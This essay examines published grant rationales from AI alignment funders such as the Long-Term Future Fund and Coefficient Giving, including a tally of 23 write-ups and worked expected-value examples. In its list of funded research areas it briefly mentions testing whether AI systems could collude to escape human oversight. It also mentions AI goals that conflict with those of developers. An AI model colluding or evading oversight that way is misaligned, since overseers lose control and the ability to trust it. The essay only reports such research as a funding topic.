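# What published grant rationales reveal about how alignment funders evaluate uncertain research

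## Who funds alignment research, and what do they publish about their decisions?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. Companies that develop AI pay for some of this work. Much of the rest depends on grants from a handful of philanthropic funds and, more recently, from governments. Some of these funders publish grant rationales, which explain why they made or refused a grant. Outsiders rely mostly on these rationales, along with a few first-person accounts by grantmakers, to learn how funders decide which research is promising.

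### Why the value of the work is hard to judge in advance

Alignment research has no market price, because nobody buys a proof that some future AI system would accept being switched off. Its funders therefore can't judge it by sales, as a company eventually can with the research it pays for. Its results also come slowly. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist today, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that methods that work on current models may fail on later ones, so an experiment that succeeds this year may turn out a decade later to have been irrelevant.

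Experts also disagree about what would count as progress. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that relied on part-time grantmakers, supported Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science who was working on "impact measures". These are equations meant to capture how much an AI agent changes its surroundings, so that a designer could limit the change. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), thought such work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and several researchers he had consulted agreed. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited by it. He wrote that without their endorsement he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size.

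Four years later Habryka recommended another $220,000 for Turner. In a later payout report from the fund, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), he wrote that he still disagreed strongly with the direction of the research. But he considered the grants to Turner probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner had drawn more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he had thought fruitless. The same report includes a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy for a highly mathematical research programme. Habryka had engaged little with its central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them to him simply, so he relied on references and on the quality of Kosoy's remarks in other discussions.

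### The funders and their forms of publication

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its technical safety team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. That year it also ran an open call for technical safety proposals in 21 research areas. It offered roughly $40 million, and more if the applications were good enough, according to the Longterm Wiki,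 a database of grant records.

Coefficient Giving now makes grants faster and in larger amounts. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about the institute. Staff time has become the scarce resource. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member explains that the team closed a call for proposals so that grantmakers could seek out founders for projects nobody had proposed.

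The public mostly sees a short page per grant. The entry for ARENA, a programme that trains machine-learning engineers for alignment work, is typical. As copied in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, it gives the sum (£845,790, about $1.04 million), a line on what the programme does, the date of the previous grant and the budget area. It includes no doubts and no reason for preferring ARENA to another programme. In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants...*, Grilo (2024) examined the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas. The main text was one paragraph long in 23 of the 30 cases, although the grants averaged about $14 million. Most of those areas have nothing to do with AI, so the count describes the funder's general practice, not the AI team's in particular.

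The brevity is deliberate. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of the organisation, announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Its reasons had come to depend on long conversations with specialists, which take a lot of time to explain to outsiders. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken more than 70 hours of his own time and still gave only an outline. He also worried that opponents in policy disputes could use detailed write-ups to anticipate a grantee's moves.

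Grilo's readers disagreed about whether those drawbacks are as serious as they look. One of them, MathiasKB, expected that if the funder published its internal analyses, somebody would find real errors, others would call the work irresponsible, and the funder would lose more in reputation than it gained in accuracy. Another, cata, pointed to GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public and publishes its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets. People regularly criticize those spreadsheets, and GiveWell remains well regarded. This is a good example, but GiveWell's readers have a reason to read patiently because they are deciding where to give their own money. A third commenter, Jason, pointed out that a funder could publish much more than one paragraph without publishing a complete internal analysis.

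The Long-Term Future Fund has published much more of its reasoning than any other funder. Its payout reports name the evaluator for each longer write-up, who explains in the first person what persuaded them and what still bothered them. The fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That total is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone. The fund is now closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers want to spend their time on other projects, and that they found some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, legally awkward for the charity that houses the fund. It also sets out a plan to spend three quarters of the remaining $3.7 million or so on existing applicants and similar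 projects, and to use the other quarter to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers intend to make their last grants in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The successor has promised quarterly reports with a selection of reasoned write-ups, the first of them before the end of 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts of its grants but not the reasons for them. It organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and relies on recommenders, who evaluate applications and direct part of the money through a formal procedure called the S-process. The fund's totals grew from $2 million in its first round, in late 2019, to about $42 million over two rounds in 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculates that about $29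 million of the $34.33 million allocated in 2025 went to AI. Nine of that year's twelve recommenders let the fund print their names in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), but recommenders' evaluations stay private unless the applicant agrees to wider sharing. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million and announce the results between September and November. Habryka has started *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that uses the S-process for several donors at once and aimed to distribute about $20 million in its first round.

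Manifund is a website where regrantors, people to whom a donor has given a budget to spend on their own judgement, make grants and comment on them publicly. Grilo found that these comments are usually a few paragraphs long. Manifund moved about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025 and about $3 million in the first half of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest whose figures are often best guesses. Longview Philanthropy, by contrast, shares its private fund reports with donors but not with the public, as *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains. Longview advises wealthy donors and directed around $60 million to AI safety in 2025.

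Public bodies and companies publish their procedures more readily than their judgements. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, funded by governments, charities and AI companies, received more than 800 applications for its first round. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, with £27 million available in total. The institute described three of the winning projects at some length, including what the researchers will do and why the topic matters, but not what the reviewers doubted. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar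 programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 with several philanthropic partners, publishes less. In December 2025 it announced 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists their names and project titles, but not how much each received or why they were chosen. The remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks, according to the fund's main page, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

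The table shows the size of a typical grant and the text that usually accompanies it. The 2025 figures for Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its total is higher than the $351 million above because it counts public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds.

| Funder and period | Total | Grants | Average grant | Usual public text |
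|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $400M | 226 | $1.8M | One paragraph, few reasons |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $35M | 89 | $390,000 | Recipient, amount, a few words |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27M | 60 | £450,000 | Selection criteria; some project descriptions |
| AI Safety Fund, December 2025 | $5M | 11 | $450,000 | Recipient and title |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.2M | 327 | $37,000 | One sentence; several paragraphs for a few |
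| Manifund, 2025 | $6M | 234 | $26,000 | A few paragraphs of comments |

The smallest grants come with the fullest published reasoning. A study of published rationales therefore mostly shows how people decide on grants of five or low six figures, often for one researcher's salary, and its findings may not apply to a decision about $160 million.

### The vocabulary of a grant rationale

Grantmakers explain their decisions with a few recurring terms, and two grants from the 2023 payout report illustrate three of them. Conjecture, an AI company, asked for $72,827 to bring Japanese AI researchers together with alignment researchers. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the request, described its theory of change, the steps by which a project is supposed to lead to a good outcome. Talented people would meet alignment researchers, and some would change fields or start collaborating. Linchuan Zhang recommended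 $200,000 for three engineers who were building Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money. One reason was counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Without the grant, the engineers might have spent their time on something Zhang thought less useful. Zhang also cited their track record, what applicants have already done that is relevant to the proposed work, pointing to how quickly they wrote software and to praise from early users. Zhang wrote that these two considerations were enough, so the theory of change for play-money markets played no part in the original decision.

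An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, such as a result that helps others build dangerous systems. Adverse selection occurs when the projects still seeking money tend to be ones that better-informed funders have declined.

The managers of the new Transformative AI Fund expect most of their grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to pay for the rest. This is hits-based giving, and a small invented example shows how it can make sense. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000 each. Every grant has a 1 in 100 chance of producing research worth $20 million to the world, and otherwise produces nothing. The expected value of one grant is

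0.01 × $20,000,000 = $200,000,

four times its cost, even though the grant will fail 99 times in 100. An estimate of this kind, which somebody builds from a few guessed quantities, is a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

An evaluator's guess about the chance of success can decide whether a grant is made. A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant. If the bar is three dollars of value for each dollar spent, a grant could clear it when the evaluator puts the chance of success at 1 in 100 and miss it at 1 in 200. Hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by reading a research proposal. A marginal grant is one so close to the bar that slightly more or less money in the fund would change the decision.

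Results are a poor check on the managers' guesses, at least in the short run. If each grant has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose the managers were too optimistic and the true chance of success was 1 in 500. Each $50,000 grant then buys only $40,000 of expected value, so the fund is wasting money, and the chance of 100 straight failures rises to about 82%. One hundred failures would therefore be some evidence against the managers' estimate, but only by a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Real grants also have middling outcomes, which provide more evidence. Even so, retrospective evaluation, which compares what a grant produced with what the funder expected, is less conclusive than one might hope, so the reasons funders gave at the time are worth examining.

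### How the public record is filtered

The published reasons cover only some grants. Bergal and colleagues report on 327 grants, and 52 of the grantees asked for no public report. Their grants came to $1.41 million, about 12% of the money paid out. Fund staff have attributed most such requests to people who did not want a visible link with effective altruism, the movement the fund grew out of, and only a small minority to information hazards. The brevity of the public entries leaves a larger gap. Grilo counted 15 write-ups of a few paragraphs in the same payout report and found a single sentence for each of the others, so fewer than one grant in twenty has a public explanation longer than a sentence. The fund had supported Turner several times before the $220,000 grant, and Habryka noted that only the first of the earlier grants he listed had a public write-up.

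In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round, members made decisions through independent votes and discussion, but the member most excited about a grant wrote its summary, if that person had time. The summaries therefore present the advocate's case and include sceptics' views only where the advocate chose to report them. A summary's length doesn't indicate confidence, because it depended on how much time the writer had. Habryka wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* that more "publicly defensible" arguments existed for some of his grants, but that he had given the ones that actually persuaded him.

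Grantees read grant write-ups before the public does. The Long-Term Future Fund showed them its payout reports and considered their preferences about what to include. Open Philanthropy also let grantees comment on pending write-ups, and some drafts were negotiated for weeks or even months. Doubts about a person's ability or character seem most likely to be cut or softened in this process, but some still get published. For example, Parikh's published account of the Conjecture workshop mentions the "questionable integrity and judgement" of the company's chief executive.

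Some rationales also mix the original reasons with hindsight. Zhang's notes on Manifold date from March 2022, after early unease about the grant had turned to enthusiasm. A postscript from June 2023 is less enthusiastic, partly because money for such projects had become scarcer and $200,000 now looked more expensive. Zhang dated both passages, so readers can separate them, but many write-ups have no such dates.

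Karnofsky explained in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's programme officers would write their recommendations for internal use while other staff wrote the public versions, so the published text was entirely separate from the one used to make the decision. The organisation would also delay publishing even the date, amount and recipient of a grant where this might expose its tactics or invite harassment. Refusals hardly appear in any funder's record.

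## Which reasons come up most often?

Many funders tell applicants what they are looking for before a funding round, and a few explain their grants afterwards. The explanations give a better idea of what moved the evaluator because each is tied to one person and one project, whereas a list of criteria is easy to write when nobody has to apply it to a hard case.

### What funders ask for

An applicant's topic matters a lot in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a call for technical proposals from Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving. The funder starred eight of its 21 research areas as favourites and marked three with a dagger to show that it would hold them to a high bar. Most of the favourites involve experiments on language models, such as tests of whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight. The three with daggers are conceptual work on the risks of powerful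 AI, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and new model designs that people could interpret more easily. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance.

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. If it looked promising, the funder asked for research plans, organisational structure, a timeline and a budget. These and a short video call were usually enough to decide on a small grant. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their biggest concerns, and new organisations faced more checks and a higher standard.

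Open Philanthropy also told applicants that it might ask how their proposal related to two dangers. One is that AI agents of roughly human ability acquire goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. The other is that today's safety methods stop working once AI systems far surpass people. This amounts to asking for a theory of change, but applicants need only argue that their work bears on the danger, not that the danger is real. For policy work, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance has a separate section of assessment criteria and describes what the funder wants from research projects, training programmes and existing organisations.

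The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, has published more general criteria. Grantmakers from the Long-Term Future Fund launched it in December 2023, and the sample grants in ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* are ones they had made for the older fund. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists six factors:

- a theory of change, preferably a clear one, though a vaguer case can succeed if the project looks good enough
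- a track record, especially in a related area, though newcomers to AI safety can show promise in other ways
- what the applicant could do with additional money, as distinct from the value of their existing work
- hits-based giving, on the model of venture capital
- information value, meaning what the grant could teach this fund and others
- effects on the wider field, including its healthy growth and the integrity of the people in it

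The fund also tries to screen out grants that could do harm by speeding up AI progress or by making dangerous AI look safe, which could make people complacent.

One evaluator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores. The application passes if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Each score covers the application as a whole and the criteria have no weights, so two managers who both give +3 may have different reasons.

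### A tally of 23 write-ups

The grants compared here come from three payout reports: the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) and *May 2021* (2021), and the report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues on the eleven months to March 2024. The tally covers grants for research on alignment or on AI forecasting and strategy, including grants for research degrees and for publishing finished work, but excludes camps, courses, podcasts and self-study.

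The eight grants from 2019 went to Shahar Avin, David Girardo, Nikhil Kunapuli, Tegan McCaslin, Anand Srinivasan, Alex Turner, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Ought, a nonprofit that tries out alignment ideas in practical applications. The twelve from 2021 went to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, Amon Elders, David Krueger, David Manheim, McCaslin, David Reber, Adam Shimi, Turner, John Wentworth, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and two anonymous researchers, who received $33,000 and $41,869. The three from the 2024 report went to Joshua Clymer, to Gabriel Mukobi, and to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid jointly. The tally excludes Logan Smith's grant, which is also in the 2024 report.

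A reason counts if the evaluator raised it at all, for or against the grant. Quotations from applications and later notes on outcomes do not count. "Without the grant" covers whether other funders would pay, whether anyone else would do the work, and how much difference extra money would make. "Possible harm" means damage, not just failure.

| Reason | 2019 (8) | 2021 (12) | 2024 (3) | All (23) | Where it appears |
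|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | 7 | 12 | 3 | 22 | All but Ought |
| Path to impact | 4 | 11 | 3 | 18 | All but Avin, Girardo, Kunapuli, Ought, Manheim |
| Without the grant | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 | McCaslin (both), MIRI, Ought, CHAI, Elders, Krueger, Manheim, Shimi, Turner (2021), anonymous ($41,869) |
| Endorsement | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | Avin, Girardo, MIRI, Turner (both), CHAI, Manheim, Reber, Wentworth, anonymous ($33,000) |
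| Possible harm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | MIRI, Turner (both), CHAI, Mukobi, Thiergart and MacDiarmid |
| Value of information | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | MIRI, Thiergart and MacDiarmid |

One reader made this tally, and another would classify some cases differently. The track record figure includes Carauleanu and Clymer, whose write-ups mention how little they had done in technical AI safety, and Reber, for whom the evaluator relied on the record of a collaborator, Michael Cohen. Without those three, the figure falls to 19 and its lead over path to impact nearly disappears. The bottom of the table is less sensitive to such differences. A second reader would have to find value of information in six more write-ups for it to appear in even a third of them.

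Evaluators may have considered a reason even if they didn't write it down. None of the three 2024 write-ups mentions what would have happened without the grant. But in the same report, Zhang and colleagues announce a higher bar for grants in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, because other funders and employers now support more of it. The fund was considering what others would pay for, but for a whole research area at once.

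A write-up can also mention a reason that had little influence on the decision. In his 2019 write-up of McCaslin's grant, Oliver Habryka described the research he had read as promising, but added that this brief assessment was not why he recommended the grant. He mainly wanted to give a researcher who had just left a job enough money to find the right place to work. The 2019 count also includes path to impact for Turner's grant because Habryka discussed it, although he raised it as a reason for doubt.

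### How the writer and the year change the reasons

In the 2019 report, Matt Wage explained Avin's $40,000 grant in 40 words. Habryka wrote roughly a thousand words on MIRI's $50,000 grant, about half of them on why he had not recommended more. Alex Zhu's three write-ups describe different research programmes but end with almost identical reasons: the directions are promising, and Zhu learns a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the applicant. A tally counts each write-up equally, so some of the gaps in the 2019 column reflect only how much each manager wrote.

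Length explains less of the 2021 column, where nearly every write-up runs to several paragraphs. Adam Gleave wrote four of the twelve, discussed what would happen without the grant in all four, and cited no endorsements. Evan Hubinger wrote five, cited endorsements in four, and discussed what would happen without the grant in only one. Part of the difference may come from the applicants. Gleave's included two doctoral students and a new Cambridge lab, all in academia, which has many other sources of money, so it was natural to ask why those sources weren't enough. Most of Hubinger's grants went to small independent projects, where an established researcher's opinion was some of the best evidence he could get. Since only one manager wrote up each grant, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the applicants and how much from the managers.

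Gleave also came closest to a calculation. For the anonymous doctoral student who received $41,869 over two years, Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, which works out at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would be very keen to buy an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time at $50, weakly favour it at $100, and lean against it at $200. These thresholds could move fourfold in either direction depending on the person. The price of an hour is fairly explicit, but the result still depends on a judgement of the student, which the write-up supports by citing the student's publications and internships.

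Hubinger usually began with whether the research made sense on his own view of the alignment problem, then discussed the people involved. He called three of his five grants speculative, and two of those three were for less than $3,500. Habryka's 2021 write-up on Turner consists mostly of quotations from Habryka's earlier write-ups. He explained that he had not investigated much further because the case for the grant had changed so little.

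The long explanations of 2019 had already proved hard to keep up. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report, Habryka wrote that the pandemic had disrupted his plans for longer write-ups. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he was less excited about what it could add. He estimated about a 40% chance of longer write-ups for that round or the next.

By 2024 the format had changed. Linchuan Zhang wrote all seven of the highlighted write-ups, and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed them. Zhang attributed points for and against to "fund managers" in general, and ended most write-ups on research grants with what the grantee went on to produce. The write-ups are more even-handed as a result than the advocates' summaries of 2019, but readers can no longer tell which manager had which doubt. Zhang chose these grants because they were interesting and covered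 a wide range of the fund's work, so they are not a representative sample.

More than 100 other grants in the 2024 report have only a short statement of purpose, usually in the applicant's own words. One is a $200,000 grant that Wentworth received in January 2024 to continue his research on whether AI systems would naturally form the same abstractions as people. Its public entry describes his plans in one sentence and gives no reason for funding them. When he received $35,000 in 2021 to test this, the Long-Term Future Fund published several paragraphs of reasons and added that four of its six managers had given the grant the highest possible score.

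### Where the criteria and the write-ups part

Coefficient Giving publishes too few reasons to check against its call for proposals. The ARM Fund's list is a better match for the Long-Term Future Fund's write-ups because the two funds share staff. But 20 of the 23 write-ups are at least two years older than the list, and the team changed in between, so some mismatches may have arisen only because grantmakers changed their minds.

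Endorsements are the clearest mismatch, appearing in ten write-ups but nowhere on the list of criteria. Turner's 2019 grant, at least at its full size, depended on them. Leaving them off the list is defensible, since an endorsement is only evidence that the work or the person is good. But an applicant who prepared by reading the criteria would work on a theory of change and might never realise how much it helps to have someone the evaluators trust vouch for the project. Sometimes the outside opinion also serves as a check on the fund itself. For the anonymous $33,000 grant, Hubinger asked Daniel Ziegler, then at OpenAI, to look over a decision the public could not examine, and Ziegler thought it looked "pretty solid".

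Evaluators also favour small requests, a reason the list does not mention. Hubinger applied a lower bar to Reber's request for $3,273 and Carauleanu's for $2,491 because the sums were small, though he said this was not a large factor. If the funding bar is a ratio of value to cost, a small grant should have to meet the same ratio as a large one. The cost of evaluation is a better reason to treat small grants differently. Ozzie Gooen, another manager in that round, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate. If an evaluator's time is worth $100 an hour, that evaluation costs $1,000, which is 5% of a $20,000 grant but nearly a third of Reber's. It therefore makes sense to check a very small grant less thoroughly, which is different from lowering the bar for it.

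Hits-based giving fits poorly with the ARM Fund's scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Long-Term Future Fund tends to favour a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are fairly neutral, because one manager's strong excitement seems more likely to identify a great success than mild agreement among all of them. Suppose three managers score such an application at +5, 0 and 0. Its average of 1.67 is well below the ARM Fund's threshold, while an application that all three score at +3 passes or comes very close. Managers can compensate by giving a higher score to a project that excites a colleague, but then their scores are no longer independent.

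The list singles out two harms, faster AI progress and false reassurance. Only one of the 23 write-ups, on Thiergart and MacDiarmid's methods for steering language models, mentions the danger of speeding up AI, and none mentions false reassurance. The other five write-ups that discuss harm describe risks such as bad engineers slowing down a lab or too much money distorting an organisation. Because only approved grants get write-ups, any applications the fund rejected as dangerous would be missing from the tally.

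### What a fund hopes to learn

Value of information is the worth of what a funder learns from a grant, apart from what the grant achieves directly. It can justify a grant that would otherwise fall below the bar. Take an invented case in which a fund's bar is $3 of value per dollar. It can spend $50,000 on an untried kind of project that has a 1 in 5 chance of returning $5 per dollar and otherwise returns nothing. The direct expected value is

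0.2 × 5 × $50,000 = $50,000,

only a third of the $150,000 needed to clear the bar. But suppose the fund has another $1 million to spend later. If the trial succeeds, it can move that money from projects returning $3 per dollar to projects returning $5, a gain of $2 million. The chance to do so is worth

0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000,

which lifts the total to $450,000, three times what the bar requires. This works only if the fund can tell whether the trial succeeded and has money left to act on the answer. Alignment research often fails the first condition, since evaluators may still disagree about a result years later. That would be a respectable reason to give information value little weight, although none of the evaluators offers it in the 23 write-ups.

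The two write-ups in the tally that do mention information value are about organisations and ways of working. In the MIRI write-up, Habryka considered whether funders should spread money across many organisations when they can judge an approach only after it has run for years. Thiergart and MacDiarmid's grant paid outside writers to turn finished research into academic papers, and the fund saw it partly as a test of whether this arrangement could work. In a similar case outside the tally, Daniel Eth recommended $135,000 in 2021 for the Legal Priorities Project, a new group doing legal research on the long-term future, partly because its progress or failure would provide information about the whole area.

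The ARM Fund illustrates information value with its team's first grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The fund says the team made the grant partly to learn whether such videos could have an impact, at a time when other funders were sceptical. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report, Habryka wrote a fairly long rationale for a $39,000 grant to Miles. He praised Miles's skill, accuracy and audience, and called himself "pretty confident" in the grant, but did not mention learning whether videos work. The team may have had this motive without writing it down, or may have recognised it only after the videos succeeded.

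Evaluators do learn from earlier grants, but the tally counts this as track record. Habryka wrote in 2019 that if McCaslin applied again for solo research, he would want to spend much more time reading her output. By 2021 the fund had supported her twice, and Eth recommended a further $80,401 primarily because of what she had produced with the earlier money. At least four of the twelve 2021 grants went to people the fund had supported before. When the fund makes a first grant, it seldom states what it would need to see before paying again. Zhu wrote three of the 2019 write-ups and promised in them that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work, but did not specify what they would count as a good result.

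## How do funders judge whether a line of research could work?

Most of the 23 write-ups discuss a path to impact, a chain of claims that must all hold for the money to do any good. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave one such chain in his 2017 summary of the case for MIRI's research. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes in building an advanced one. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so it makes sense to work out the basic theory first. A member of MIRI's staff called this a decent summary, though they would have reworded the claim about minor mistakes.

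An evaluator can reject any step in the argument that a line of research will make AI safer. One might expect engineers to build safe systems without a complete theory of reasoning, while another might agree that the theory is necessary but doubt that this group will find it. The early steps tend to concern things that can be checked, such as whether the applicant can do the work. The last steps concern machines that do not exist yet, and applicants often say little about them. In his 2019 application to the Long-Term Future Fund, Alex Turner described his equation for measuring an AI agent's impact in some detail, then wrote that a clear understanding of several alignment problems "will make positive AI outcomes more likely", without explaining how.

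### The olympiad books

In the same round, Mikhail Yagudin asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The book is an online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would. The organisers of both olympiads were willing to hand out the copies as prizes. Oliver Habryka divided his published rationale for the grant into three questions: how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are a good audience for it, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

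He wrote most about the book. Many of the leading people in his community had joined after reading it, including some of that round's grantees and grantmakers. He thought the book would have this effect because its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and drop the hypotheses that fail, and an attentive reader can use the same methods to work out the plot in advance. The evidence from his community is weaker than it looks, because hundreds of thousands of people have read the book, and a community that grew up partly around its author would contain many enthusiastic readers even if the book had changed almost nobody's plans.

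Habryka thought olympiads select strongly for intelligence and more weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that the contestants, who were the intended audience, are young enough to change direction. When he visited SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, he found the students unusually altruistic and ambitious. He called the team the weakest part of the argument. He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, but Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people who had printed the book in Russian.

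A little arithmetic suggests that the weakest link was somewhere else. The budget works out at $43 for each of about 650 contestants. Suppose that one in ten reads the whole book, and that one in a hundred of those readers takes up valuable work they would not otherwise have done. The expected number of such people is

650 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.65,

so each costs about $43,000, which a funder of AI safety might consider a bargain. If only one reader in a thousand changes course, the cost is $430,000. Habryka gave no figures of this sort, and his evidence can't distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand. A better team could do little about that, since delivering books to willing organisers is fairly easy.

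The grant drew a lot of criticism when Habryka posted the round's recommendations on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader named Morgan argued that it fell short of the standard of evidence that effective altruists demand of other charities. Morgan said that books about effective altruism would be a cheaper and more relevant way to recruit contestants to the movement, and that a link to a lecture by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Morgan also argued that olympiad contestants were the people who least needed to be taught reasoning. Defenders answered that recruitment was not the main aim. They wanted contestants to think better and more independently about the long-term future, and they did not think skill at olympiad problems guaranteed that.

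Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund whatever they believe is most effective, even if their evidence is hard to communicate, and then explain as much of it as they can. He expected his reasoning to persuade someone who already knew this kind of work, but not necessarily a completely independent observer. Many theories of change depend on shared background in this way. A reader who doesn't already believe that a few hundred young mathematicians could matter a great deal to the future will not accept the first step of this one.

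Some readers also feared that a set of four hardbacks, about 2,000 pages in all, would put people off, and suggested a booklet of the opening chapters. Habryka thought the choice was fairly close. He guessed that the full set would cost about $30 more than a booklet, and that a good first impression on a top contestant was easily worth $50. He told a reader worried about effective altruism's reputation that the books would not explicitly mention it. Another reader supported the choice of audience by citing a study in which gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best American mathematics programmes. But the books were for all contestants, and only about one in twelve wins gold.

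The fund did not end up paying for the books. Its managers had recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, but the Long-Term Future Fund lists 21 worth $875,150 as paid. The $48,000 difference is Yagudin's $28,000 and $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who had left a job teaching rationality workshops and wanted to work on preventing burnout. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that then housed the fund, had to approve each grant. It was still considering Yagudin's when a private donor paid for it. The charity refused Lee's because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but the charity judged it outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for that too. So neither grant went unpaid by the fund because an evaluator had changed their mind about its merits.

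### Twelve reviewers for five results

Habryka relied mostly on his own understanding of how the book affects people. Funders of technical research often lack such an understanding of the work, but they can pay specialists to read it. Open Philanthropy did this on an unusual scale in 2016, when it considered a large grant to MIRI. Most of MIRI's research was then on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how a reliable reasoner should work.

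At the funder's request, MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, it seems sensible to give a very distant digit of pi a 1 in 10 chance of being a 7 until someone calculates it, even though the digit is already logically determined. The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

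Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of results that favoured newer staff, because a larger grant would mostly pay for new hires. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked on. Four of the results were written papers, and two of the funder's four advisers reviewed each of them. The funder also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

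The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper on self-reference was a clear exception and another got very mixed reviews. The total output looked comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

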